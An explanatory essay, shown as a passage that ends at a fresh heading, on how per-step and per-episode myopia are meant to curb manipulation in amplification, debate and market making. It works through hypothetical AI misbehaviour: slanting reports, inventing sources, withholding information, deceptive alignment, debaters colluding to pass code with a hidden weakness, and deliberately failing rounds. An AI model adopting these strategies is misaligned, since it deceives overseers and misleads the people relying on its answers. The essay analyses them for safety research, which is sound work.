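# Why rewarding each component only for its own answer is meant to stop manipulation in amplification and debate

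## Amplification, debate and rewards that reach no further than one answer

Amplification and debate, both described in 2018 papers by OpenAI researchers, are methods for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check alone. Both split the work among many calls to a model. In amplification, the calls answer smaller questions and a person combines the replies. In debate, two copies of the model argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. A model that supplies one piece of a large answer could shape that piece to manipulate the final result. One proposed safeguard is to reward the model only for how well each piece answers its own question. This is meant to remove the incentive to steer the final result, because the reward doesn't depend on it.

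### Questions that nobody can check alone

To train a model, a developer needs some way to score its output. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can provide the correct labels for photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some other tasks as "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these jobs or take in enough of the material to judge someone else's attempt. A person might be able to judge an economic policy after watching growth for several years, but a model would learn very slowly from such delayed feedback.

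In practice developers fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. Optimising hard for the proxy tends to break that correlation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a model trained to raise its user satisfaction ratings, which may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into rating it highly.

### Amplification and HCH

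In amplification, a human H answers questions with help from M, the model being trained. Suppose the question is whether a city should build a tram line or add bus lanes. H may be unable to settle this in one sitting but can still see that it would help to know what the tram would cost, how many people would ride it and how long construction would close the main street. H puts these subquestions to M, reads the replies and writes an answer to the original question. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for H answering questions with access to M.

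1. H answers a question with M's help. The result is Amp(M)'s answer.
2. The developer trains M to give that same answer without help.
3. H takes on further questions with the improved M, and the loop starts again.

At first M's replies are noise, so Amp(M) does no better than H alone, and M learns only the easy answers that H can give unaided. H can then rely on M for the easy parts of somewhat harder questions, and M learns to answer those questions too. If all goes well, Amp(M) stays a little ahead of M. H breaks each question up only one level deep, because M's replies already reflect what it learned in earlier rounds.

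A person could not do this millions of times, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, and used it in H's place to generate training data. In their experiments, H was a hand-written program rather than a person, and the problems were small algorithmic ones, such as applying a permutation of 64 items up to 64 times in a row. One can split that problem by asking where an item ends up after half the applications, then asking the same question from that position. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not settle whether people can break up messier questions.

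The full process is a tree. A component, or node, is one model call that answers one subquestion. Its parent is the person or model call that asked the subquestion and uses the answer. The root answer is the final output, which goes to the user. The overseer is the person, sometimes helped by models, whose judgement supplies the training signal.

When M learns by imitating Amp(M), as above, the ideal limit is a model that already matches Amp(M) on every question (M = Amp(M)), so further training changes nothing. This limit is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and Paul Christiano first described it in January 2016. *Humans Consulting HCH*, the version he later posted as paulfchristiano (2018), describes a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without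 end. Nobody can build such a machine, and by Hubinger's account, training would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

The endless tree is useful only if each Hugh passes on easier questions than the one he received. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it, but he could if he had three lemmas, so he asks a separate copy to prove each one. The copy working on the first lemma finds that it would follow from three smaller ones. Some levels down, a copy can write out a proof directly, and the copies pass the results back up.

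Another commenter asked what a tree could do if it were limited to ten levels, with ten questions per person and one day of thought each. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version might start without calculus and reach general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic.

HCH is the limit of only the imitation version of amplification. Hubinger points out that if M instead learns to produce answers the overseer approves of, the limit is generally a different tree, containing models as well as people.

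### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping a human judge by having two copies of one model debate each other. Both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning. After training, a user can take an opening answer without running the debate.

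Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. A judge deciding alone could have gone wrong by forgetting about the passport, or by remembering it but not knowing about the faster service.

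The debaters follow one line of argument down to a point small enough for the judge to check, rather than listing every consideration that bears on Alaska and Bali. For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks a side, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number, even though the original claim covered more numbers than anyone could go through.

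Irving and colleagues state openly that the method assumes it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Debate and amplification both use AI systems to help a person with subquestions. Christiano and colleagues note that in amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion. In debate, the answers come from a debater trained to defend one particular answer to the main question.

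### How far a reward reaches

Suppose one component in the tram example estimates the cost per kilometre. The developer could reward it for the estimate alone. This is a local reward, a training signal that depends on one component's answer to its own subquestion and on nothing that happens later. The developer could instead score the root answer, the recommendation to the city, and give every component that score. This is a shared outcome reward. A component's rewards could also add up over many tasks, so that today's estimate might raise its total reward by influencing the questions the city asks next month.

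The terms "per-step myopia" and "per-episode myopia" borrow from reinforcement learning, the training of models by trial and reward, where a step is a single output and an episode is one complete run through a task. A model with per-step myopia optimizes only for its present answer, which in a tree means its answer to the present subquestion. A model with per-episode myopia optimizes for the whole of the present task, such as one debate, but for nothing beyond it.

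Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, use a button to illustrate the episode boundary. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that adds up its rewards over both episodes doesn't press it, because the total is −9, but an agent with per-episode myopia does, because it counts only the reward in this episode. Xu and Hubinger want the agent to press the button, because an agent that gives up reward now for more reward in a later episode could also behave well in training because of what that would let it do afterwards.

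The boundary between steps also matters. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a scheme in which a model earns a reward each time its message shifts a prediction of what a person will end up believing. With per-step myopia, the model should put everything that pushes the prediction its way into one message. A model that looks ahead to the rest of the episode may earn more by giving out the information in tiny pieces and collecting a reward for each, even if it is indifferent to the next episode.

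Myopic training uses only local rewards, while myopic cognition means that the trained model chooses its answer without regard to later effects. Myopic training may not produce myopic cognition, just as a seamstress paid only a fixed sum for each shirt may still sew in the hope of getting the foreman's job.

### Two kinds of manipulation

System-level manipulation means shaping an answer to influence the root answer, other components or later tasks, rather than to answer the subquestion well. The component with the cost question would do this if it inflated its figure so that the city chose buses. Single-step manipulation means winning the reward for one answer by misleading or influencing whoever scores it. The same component would do this if it cited a nonexistent engineering survey because the overseer gives higher marks to estimates backed by one.

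The motives are separate, since a component could invent the survey without caring whether the city ever builds anything. Local rewards are meant to address the inflated figure. They do not remove the incentive to invent the survey, because doing so can raise the component's reward for that single answer. The size of that incentive depends on whether the overseer scores an estimate by its closeness to an independent answer or by how good it looks on reading.

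### Where the idea came from

The idea predates both training methods. In December 2014 Christiano proposed what he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than pursuing an outcome. Expected consequences affect its choice only through the overseer's rating.

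Christiano later grouped this proposal with related ones under the name act-based agents. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) describes an act-based agent as one that considers the overseer's short-term preferences, including any preference about correcting the agent or switching it off. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that at that moment. This was an important reason for Christiano's optimism about amplification, because if a large system built from many model calls drifted a little from its overseer's values, it would still help to correct the drift.

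Evan Hubinger, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for a version of the property that an overseer could verify by inspecting a model's internals. His post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019) describes a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question. He wanted such an agent mainly to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates during training so that it can defect later. A model whose only goal is to answer the current question well has nothing to gain from that plan. In posts from 2020, Hubinger examined which kind of myopia amplification, debate and several related proposals could each use.

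Researchers have since taken the idea beyond question-answering trees. In episode 43 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA optimises each action separately against a person's sense of whether the action is generally good. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a series of actions its designers did not intend. In March 2026, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* revisited Christiano's original proposal for readers who doubt that amplification works, and treated the proposal and amplification as separate foundations of his research programme.

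## Why a component paid for its own answer has no reason to steer the tree

A component that estimates the cost of a tram line may know that its figure will affect what the city builds. According to the argument for local rewards, the component would gain nothing by using that influence even so. Hubinger developed the argument in pieces, across several posts and his survey of proposals, usually with deceptive models in mind. Applied to an amplification tree, it has four premises.

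1. The overseer scores each answer to a subquestion separately, and nothing that happens to the answer afterwards changes its score. (This concerns the reward.)
2. The better an answer fits its subquestion, the higher it scores. (This concerns the reward.)
3. The trained component ranks the answers it could give by the score it expects for this one answer, and by nothing else. (This concerns the model's motives.)
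4. The component counts only what its answer causes. It does not reason that copies of itself will choose whatever it chooses. (This concerns the model's motives.)

A component rewarded only for its own answer gains nothing from how that answer affects the root answer, other components or later tasks. It therefore has no reason to choose an answer for those effects, and it gives the answer that best fits its subquestion.

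The developer designs the scoring, so the developer can score each component only on its own answer. In debate, a debater's score depends on the whole exchange. Even in a tree, the developer can unknowingly let a score depend on what people do with the answer. Suppose a component forecasts how often a machine will fail next year, and the developer waits a year to score the forecast. If the customer reads the forecast and buys a different machine, nobody finds out how often the first one would have failed, and the forecast goes unscored. A component that expects a poor score, and loses nothing on an unscored forecast, then has a reason to discourage the customer from buying the machine. *AI safety via market making* describes a related problem in which a prediction helps to make itself true. Its remedy is a model that predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

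Under an imitation reward, the overseer scores an answer by how close it is to what the overseer would have written independently. Under an approval reward, the overseer rates the answer after reading it. Both rewards can be local, and Hubinger calls approval a single-step signal that is "entirely compatible with a myopic agent". Single-step manipulation can break the second premise under an approval reward, but the component would still have no reason to steer the root answer.

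The premises about motives are harder to secure, because myopic training may not produce myopic cognition. Hubinger contrasts a model that picks its output by "some fixed standard such as distance to HCH" with one that picks its output based on the output's consequences. In an unfinished write-up of his research agenda from around 2020, he similarly treats a model as myopic if it returns the action that its own model of HCH would return for the same input. His views have shifted since then.

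A component can meet such a standard and still think hard about the future. If the subquestion is how many people will ride the tram in 2040, a good answer requires a forecast, which may have to account for how the city will react to it. The component only has to avoid choosing its forecast in order to cause a particular reaction.

*Open Problems with Myopia* shows why the argument needs the premise about copies, using the button that gives a reward of 1 now and takes away 10 in the next episode. Suppose an agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses the button, its predecessor presumably did too, so it expects a total of -9, compared with 0 if it doesn't press. Not pressing therefore looks better, even though the agent cares only about the current episode. The components of a tree are often copies of one model, so they could reason in the same way and help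 each other against the overseer's interests. In a comment reply on *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger explained that by myopia he means an agent that leaves such considerations out. He thought that a short-sighted agent that included them could still be deceptive.

Hubinger did not think myopia was enough for safety. In his 2019 post, he wanted to combine it with a task whose best-scoring answers are safe, such as imitating a person who consults the model. He also wanted to catch models that had learned the wrong goal, using a method such as adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave.

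### A choice between two scanners

Suppose a hospital asks whether to buy scanner A or scanner B. The parent will recommend A if it has fewer than 6 failures a year, and B otherwise, and asks one component to report A's failures. The true number is 4. The overseer can establish this independently and scores the report by the formula

local reward = 1 − |report − 4| / 10.

If the component reports 4, it earns 1 and the hospital buys A. If it reports 6, it earns 0.8 and the hospital buys B. No report between 4 and 6 changes the decision, so the component has to give up at least 0.2 to change it.

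A component that cares only about its score reports 4. Suppose it also values the hospital choosing B at v, on the same scale as the reward. The honest report is worth 1 to it and the slanted report is worth 0.8 + v, so it prefers the slanted report only if v is more than 0.2. This might suggest that a weak interest in the outcome does no harm.

But the cost of slanting depends on how close the truth is to the threshold. If A averages 5.9 failures a year, and the overseer centres the reward on 5.9, reporting 6 costs only 0.01. In general, when the true figure is t and t is below 6, changing the decision costs (6 − t)/10. For a component that values B at 0.05, the sums come out like this:

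| True failures | Report | Local reward | Hospital buys | Total value to the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | A | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.80 | B | 0.85 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.00 | A | 1.00 |
| 5.9 | 6 | 0.99 | B | 1.04 |

This component slants its report whenever the true figure is between 5.5 and 6, and otherwise reports honestly. A developer who tested only on scanners with 4 failures a year would see nothing wrong with it, or with any other component whose v is below 0.2. Making the reward a hundred times larger would not solve the problem. Slanting would then reduce the component's reward by 1 when the true figure is 5.9, but still by only 0.01 when it is 5.999. If the true figure can be arbitrarily close to the threshold, only a v of zero guarantees an honest report every time.

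When answers are coarse, a small incentive to slant them may have no effect. If the true figure and the report are both whole numbers, any slant lowers the component's reward by at least 0.1, so a component with a v of 0.05 never slants. But most answers in a real tree would be paragraphs of text, and a small change of wording can slant a paragraph with almost no loss of reward.

When v is zero, the component has no reason to prefer B. This is weaker than having a reason to be honest, and the difference matters when two answers score the same. Suppose A averages 5.5 failures a year and the component has to report a whole number. Reports of 5 and 6 both earn 0.95, but 5 leads the hospital to choose A and 6 leads it to choose B. The component is indifferent between them, and we can't predict from the argument which it will give.

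Uncertainty makes such ties much more common. Say the component thinks that 4 failures and 8 failures are equally likely. A report of 5 would be wrong by 1 or 3, and a report of 7 would be wrong by 3 or 1. Every report from 4 to 8 is wrong by 2 on average and has an expected reward of 0.8, so the component can choose either scanner without lowering its expected reward. The developer could break this tie by penalising the square of the error, which makes 6 the single best report. It is less clear how to break ties between written answers. Two accurate paragraphs could earn the same score even if one mentions that the failures were short and the other mentions that two of them interrupted emergency scans.

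Something other than the reward decides these cases, perhaps a habit left over from training. But a component that cared even slightly about the outcome would decide all of them in its own favour.

### Tracing the paths to the reward

Causal influence diagrams show the same thing without numbers. Each has nodes for an agent's decision, its reward and other variables, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Tom Everitt and colleagues have used these diagrams to analyse training processes. By their criterion, an agent has an instrumental incentive to control a variable, as a means to more reward, only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its reward.

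Under a local reward, the scanner component's score depends directly on its report and on the true number of failures. The report cannot change the true number, so the component cannot raise its score that way. The report does influence the parent's recommendation and, through it, the purchase, but neither of these affects the score. The component therefore has no instrumental incentive to control the recommendation or the purchase, even though it affects both.

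Under a shared outcome reward, a component's report affects the recommendation, and the recommendation's score affects the component's reward, so the component has an incentive to control the recommendation. That would be welcome if the developer could recognise a good recommendation, but amplification is meant for questions where this is hard. If the developer tends to be impressed by B because it is newer, the component gets more reward by reporting 6. The report can also affect the recommendation through the rest of the tree, by changing which subquestion the parent asks next and therefore what another component answers.

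The forecast that the developer scores a year later also has such a path, from the forecast through the purchase to the score, because the purchase determines whether anyone scores the forecast. An approval reward has a shorter path, from the answer through the overseer's impression of it to the score. Cutting every link to later events leaves this path in place, because it involves only one answer and its evaluation.

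These diagrams show only the reward. A diagram of the component's motives would instead end in whatever the component itself values. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post that proposes a decision rule for myopic agents, uses diagrams of this second type. If a component values B at 0.05, such a diagram has an arrow from the purchase to the component's own utility, and therefore a path through the recommendation, even if the developer has made the training reward perfectly local.

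"Lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT) modifies ordinary causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects. An LCDT agent also chooses this way, but first it cuts the last link in every causal path from its decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. An LCDT component would therefore treat the parent's recommendation as independent of its report. Even if it valued B very highly, it would not expect slanting its report to bring B about. The agent makes these cuts only when it decides, so at other times it can keep an accurate model in which its actions influence people.

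This rule limits what the agent can do. If a person approves or rejects the agent's actions, the agent cuts its link to that person and expects the same verdict whatever it does. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that such an agent could not even ask a human to open a door. The agent does better at imitation, where the person's action does not depend on the agent's, so there is no link to cut. The rule also works only if the agent's model of the world marks the right things as agents. If the model represented the parent as a mechanism with no agent in it, the agent would leave the link to the parent intact and could manipulate the parent.

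About two years of earlier discussion had left open whether a developer could find a missing path inside a trained model. In the 2019 post, evhub suggested looking for a "stop gradient", a boundary in the model's picture of the world that its search for good actions does not cross. He thought models with such boundaries might be fairly common. An agent with preferences about the world already optimises in one direction only, because it changes its beliefs to match the world and not the reverse. However, a model with a stop gradient could still search for a good policy and find one that has no stop gradient.

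### Strategies that stop paying

Slanting a report is the simplest example of a strategy that stops being worthwhile under a local reward. The slant changes the recommendation, but the component gets no reward for that, and it loses reward because its report is less accurate.

A component that counts only its present reward gains nothing by withholding information, because withholding works by raising later rewards. Suppose the component knows that three of A's four failures came from a cable that the manufacturer has since replaced. If its rewards added up over the whole task, it could leave out the cable, wait for the parent to ask what had caused the failures, and collect another reward for the explanation. It might also save the fact until it would do more to change the parent's mind.

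Katja Grace's earlier proposal, "How to buy a truth from a liar", was to reward a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. It ran into this same difficulty, and Christiano eventually judged it untenable for that reason. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger saw the need for a short-sighted informant as more of an advantage than a defect, because he thought almost any approach would need some form of myopia. The scoring still has to reward completeness. The formula in the scanner example covers only the number of failures, so a component with no interest in the outcome would have no incentive either to mention the cable or to omit it.

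A component might also plant content meant for other components. Its failure report could include a remark that B is cheap to repair, in the hope that the parent will pass this on to the component that estimates repair costs. Or it could describe the failures in alarming terms so that the parent asks about safety next and never asks about the price. Both tactics work by changing other answers, and the scores for those answers go to other components. If the overseer marks down irrelevant remarks, planting them lowers the component's own score. If the overseer ignores them, the component has no reason either to include them or to leave them out. Misleading text can also spread through a tree without any component having planted it, and local rewards do not address that problem.

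### Making the person easier to predict

Imitative amplification allows a further strategy, in which the model M makes its own prediction task easier. The developer trains M to imitate a person who is reading M's own answers, so M has some influence over the behaviour it will have to predict. If M gives full answers, the person thinks about them and writes something subtle, and M has to predict both its own answers and what the person will make of them. Returning a blank leaves the person with only their own knowledge, so M has only the person to predict. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a version in which a model gives a human a simple plan because it will later have to imitate the human carrying out that plan.

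Invented figures show when this would raise M's total reward. Suppose M earns 0.9 on the subquestion for a detailed failure report, but the report leads the person to write a complicated recommendation, and M earns only 0.5 for imitating it. A one-word report earns M 0.6, and the person falls back on a stock reply that M can imitate for 0.95. Over the two answers, M earns 1.55 with the one-word report and 1.4 with the detailed one. A model that counts only the reward for its present answer gives the detailed report, because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

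*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* contains a more extreme case. An agent has to imitate a person several times in a row. If it fails every round before the last, the person will copy the agent in the last round, which guarantees a match. Otherwise the person acts at random in that round. The reward for matching in the last round is so large that an agent following ordinary causal decision theory fails all the earlier rounds on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes its early actions can't affect the person's later ones, so it imitates the person correctly in the earlier rounds.

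The post also considers an agent that predicts HCH using an internal model and can modify itself. Under ordinary causal decision theory, the agent would change its internal model of HCH into one that always gives the same answer, since that is easier to match. An LCDT agent sees neither benefit nor harm in modifying itself. The post assumes that it will then do nothing, because that takes the least effort. This is a reasonable guess about how an agent breaks ties, but it does not follow from the decision rule.

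Hubinger lists preventing blank or simple answers as a possible side benefit of myopia for competitiveness, since such answers would make a tree useless before they made it dangerous. This matters because critics expected myopia to make models less capable. In a comment on Hubinger's 2019 post, TurnTrout wrote that myopia felt like "the wrong shape". TurnTrout argued that models deceive to gain power, so it would be better to penalise a model for becoming more able to achieve its objective, which would probably sacrifice less capability. Hubinger agreed that myopia might be a large handicap in a scheme where the model learns a person's values. In amplification he expected the opposite, because a model that looks ahead might output blanks while a myopic one would approximate HCH. He added that without a way to guarantee myopia, a capable model might only be pretending to be myopic.

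Another commenter, abramdemski, asked how short a horizon would have to be. A system that looked only one second ahead would use up all the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second half. In a tree, a component's horizon ends when it finishes its answer rather than after a fixed time. This partly addresses the worry, because the component has no use for influence it could exercise only after answering. It may still have a use for more computing power while it is answering, and none of the four premises rules out taking it.

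### When components care about the root answer

HCH appeals to Hubinger partly because all the optimisation in it should come from people, whom the developer can choose and instruct. Components that value the root answer would add another source of optimisation. Each would have a reason to gain influence over the tree, and those with different preferences would compete for control of it.

Suppose the parent asks two components to report scanner A's failures, and recommends A if the average of the two reports is below 6. The truth is 4, and each component receives the same local reward as before. One component also values B at 0.5, and the other values A at 0.5. If both report 4, the component that favours B can do better by reporting 8, which lowers its local reward by 0.4 but raises the average to 6. The component that favours A can then switch the decision back by reporting 3.9, which lowers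 its local reward by 0.01. The first component can respond with a slightly higher report, and so on, until the report it needs would lower its local reward by more than 0.5. It then goes back to 4. The component that favours A no longer needs to slant its report, so it also goes back to 4, and the cycle can start again. No pair of reports is stable, and the parent cannot rely on the average even though both components know the truth. If neither cared about the purchase, both would report 4 and neither would gain by changing.

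Components that are copies of one model may well share a goal, which could be worse. Suppose twenty components each report the failures of one part of the scanner, and the parent adds up the reports. The true total is again 4. If each component adds 0.1 to its figure, the total reaches 6 and the hospital buys B, while each component loses only 0.01 of its reward. This is worthwhile for a component that values B at 0.02, as long as it expects the other nineteen to do the same. A component acting alone would lose 0.2. With two hundred components, each would need to add only 0.01 and would lose 0.001.

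## Why a debater can be indifferent to other debates but not to its own

In a tree, the developer can score each answer separately and ignore what happens to it afterwards. Debate doesn't allow this, because a debater may make ten statements but its reward depends on a single verdict at the end. It therefore has to choose each statement for what will follow, including the opponent's reply and the judge's reaction to that reply.

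The debate about prime numbers shows why the developer can't simply switch to local rewards. When Bob picks the half of the range where he thinks Alice's count is wrong, the judge can't yet tell whether he picked well. Bob benefits only many rounds later, when the judge tests a single number. With per-step myopia, Bob would have no reason to pick the right half. The developer could ask the judge to score every statement immediately, but the judge would then have to assess claims that are too big to check.

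In a causal influence diagram of a debate, a path runs from each of a debater's statements through the opponent's reply, the judge's beliefs and the verdict to the debater's reward. The debater therefore has an instrumental incentive to control what the judge believes. The developer can't cut this path without also cutting off the reward.

### What per-episode myopia removes

Hubinger's solution is to treat the whole debate as one episode. In *AI safety via market making*, he writes that debate is compatible with per-episode myopia and "basically requires it", because a debater without it would try to maximise its reward across all its debates.

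The argument about trees then applies to debate, with the whole debate as one long answer and the verdict as its score. Nothing the user or the developer does after the verdict can change that score, so a debater that optimizes only for it has no reason to choose its statements for their effects after the debate.

Suppose a debater arguing for the tram knows a misleading way of presenting costs that judges reliably fall for, and the developer trains judges to recognise any trick that is discovered. If the debater maximises its total reward over many debates, it might save the trick for a more valuable question and accept a loss today. It might also use a few statements to build the reputation of a consultancy it plans to cite next month, even though this slightly lowers its chance of winning now. A debater with per-episode myopia does neither, because both strategies reduce its reward in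 the current debate.

The same reasoning applies to deceptive alignment, Hubinger's main worry. A model that cares only about the present debate has no reason to argue honestly in training just so that it can pursue other goals after deployment.

Per-episode myopia removes the motive for these strategies, but their effects can still occur. A debater will praise the consultancy if doing so helps it win today's debate, and the judge may still believe the praise next month.

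Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, uses "myopic" differently. He counts debate as myopic because the developer doesn't reward debaters for their effects on the outside world. A debater can therefore plan all ten of its statements in advance and still be myopic, as long as it doesn't plan for anything after the verdict. Hubinger would say that the same debater has per-episode but not per-step myopia. They agree about how the reward works, but a reader who thinks Ngo means per-step myopia would wrongly conclude that a debater has no reason to manipulate the judge.

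### What it leaves to the opponent

A debater with per-episode myopia can still use any tactic that helps it win the current debate. It can invent a survey, hide a weak point in a long statement, or make a claim so late that too few rounds remain to refute it. This is single-step manipulation in which the step is the whole debate. Unlike a component in a tree, which has only one answer in which to mislead its overseer, a debater can spread the attempt over many statements and adjust it to the judge's reactions.

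Debate relies on the opponent to deter this manipulation. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent gains what the manipulator loses and has as much reason to expose an invented survey as the manipulator has to invent one.

Some invented figures show how much the opponent has to achieve. Suppose an honest case for the tram wins 60% of the time. A case with an invented survey wins 80% of the time if nobody discredits the survey, and 10% of the time if the opponent does. If the opponent discredits it with probability e, the debater's chance of winning is

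0.8 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e = 0.8 − 0.7e.

Inventing the survey stops being worthwhile once e, the chance that the opponent discredits it, is above 2/7, or about 29%. To discredit it, the opponent has to notice the invention and also convince the judge. An opponent that notices 90% of inventions and convinces the judge in 30% of those cases discredits only 27% of them. The debater then wins 61% of the time with the invented survey, which is still slightly more often than without it.

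In Hubinger's version of debate, each debater can also question a saved copy of the other, taken when it made a particular statement, and inspect that copy with transparency tools, which are methods for reading a model's internal workings. The developer rewards the debater for finding deception this way. A debater that invented the survey would have to answer questions about it consistently, even though its opponent could inspect its internal workings.

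Theoretical work often defines success so that the honest side wins whatever the other side does. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calls a protocol a debate for a given yes-or-no problem only if the honest side can always force the correct outcome. Its verifier is a fixed procedure that reads a limited number of bits, so flattery affects it only if the procedure happens to respond to flattery. A human judge offers no such assurance, because exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out. Debaters can also learn to exploit a model judge, as they did in training runs cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), even though debate improved accuracy on mathematical problems in those runs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026),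 a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, lists making judges harder to exploit as future work.

### Debaters who spare each other

An opponent is useful only if it attacks the other debater. *Non-myopia stories* compares repeated debates to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Debaters that meet repeatedly and care about future debates could agree, openly or tacitly, not to expose each other.

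The comparison needs one addition. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the scores in every debate add up to zero, and so do the totals over a thousand debates. Two debaters that cared only about their scores could not both gain from a pact. They need something else that both value. For example, both might want the developer to approve a piece of code with a hidden weakness that they could use later. Suppose each values this at 0.2, and it happens only if neither attacks. Evenly matched debaters that both attack win half the time each, for an average of 0. One debater's payoffs are then:

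| | Opponent attacks | Opponent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Debater attacks | 0 | 1 |
| Debater holds back | −1 | 0.2 |

In a single debate, attacking is better whatever the opponent does. Now suppose the two debaters expect to meet indefinitely, weight each debate by a factor of 0.9 relative to the one before, and never trust each other again after a betrayal. Holding back is worth 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + ..., or 2 in total. Betrayal is worth 1 now and nothing afterwards, so neither debater gains by breaking their pact to hold back. With these payoffs, that is true whenever the factor is above 0.8.

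A debater with per-episode myopia gives later debates a weight of zero. It compares 1 with 0.2 and attacks. If the shared benefit comes only after the debate, as with the code, the debater ignores that too and compares 1 with 0.

Per-episode myopia doesn't help if the debaters share a large enough benefit within the debate. Suppose the developer gives both sides a bonus for ending a debate early, to save the judge's time. If the bonus is bigger than the reward for winning, both will hold back even if neither cares about the future. Any reward that both sides can earn together weakens the guarantee that a zero-sum score provides.

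Uncertainty about who gets the reward can have the same effect. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a prisoner's dilemma with a 50% chance that the players' actions will be swapped. Each player then averages its own payoff with the other's. In the table above, attacking an opponent that holds back would be worth 0, the average of 1 and −1, while holding back would be worth 0.2. This is a minor worry because a debater usually knows which side it is on, but two copies of one model might also coordinate by reasoning alone.

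### Paying for each change of mind

Hubinger wanted a scheme that resembled debate but needed only per-step myopia, partly because he expected per-step myopia to be easier to check for. In *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what a person will believe about a question at the end of the process. A second model then writes a message meant to move that prediction as far as possible. The person sees the message, the first model predicts again, and these steps repeat until the prediction settles. The developer then deploys the first model and discards the second.

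The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. A trader who can influence the event makes money by buying shares and then moving its probability away from the current price. If the price stays stable with such traders present, none of them can profit by influencing the event further. Hubinger replaced the event with a person's final opinion and the traders' influence with arguments. A stable prediction should then match the opinion the person would hold after hearing every argument that could change it. By his account, a debate covers only the best arguments for the two most convincing positions.

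The developer rewards the predictor for how close each prediction comes to the person's final belief, and the persuader for how far each message moves the prediction. The persuader's reward is local, or nearly so, because it depends on a single message and the change that immediately follows. The predictor's reward depends on the final belief, which comes later, so Hubinger wanted the predictor to be myopic too, to keep it from making its own predictions come true.

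A far-sighted persuader could earn much more by giving out its information in pieces. Suppose, as a simplification, that the developer pays it the size of each change in the prediction. The prediction that the tram will attract enough passengers starts at 0.5. The persuader cites high passenger numbers from a similar city, which raises the prediction to 0.9 and earns it 0.4. But it also knows that the other city had no buses at the time, and that its trams stayed full after buses arrived. If it reveals these facts one at a time, the prediction might fall to 0.2 and then return to 0.9. The three payments of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 total 1.8, though the person ends up with the same belief as after the first argument.

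Suppose that putting all three facts in one message would raise the prediction to 0.92, because it answers an obvious doubt in advance. A persuader with per-step myopia sends this message because the immediate reward is 0.42 instead of 0.4. A far-sighted persuader accepts the lower first reward to get the 1.4 that follows.

This depends on the full message being at least slightly more convincing than the shorter one. If both raised the prediction to 0.9, a myopic persuader would be indifferent between them. If it sent the shorter one, it would still reveal the fact about the buses afterward, because the fall to 0.2 would then bring a reward of 0.7. Per-step myopia removes the motive for planning such swings, but a persuader can still cause them without planning to. A good predictor would reduce the problem by anticipating all three messages and keeping its prediction near 0.9 throughout.

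Market making does not prevent persuasion within a single message. Hubinger acknowledges that it could settle on a false belief if the person finds false arguments more convincing than true ones. Debate relies on an opponent to expose lies, whereas in market making the persuader is expected to correct its own earlier lies, because exposing one moves the prediction again and earns another reward.

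Replacing the opponent may also reduce the range of problems the scheme can solve. A commenter on Hubinger's post considered adding up N numbers when each argument can mention only two of them. A debate can halve the list each round, as with the prime numbers, so it needs about log N rounds, or 20 for a million numbers. In market making, the person has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the messages have to cover all million numbers. Hubinger replied that the persuader could cite the predictor's answers for the two halves. This works if those answers are already reliable and the citations are never circular.

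### Prover-estimator debate

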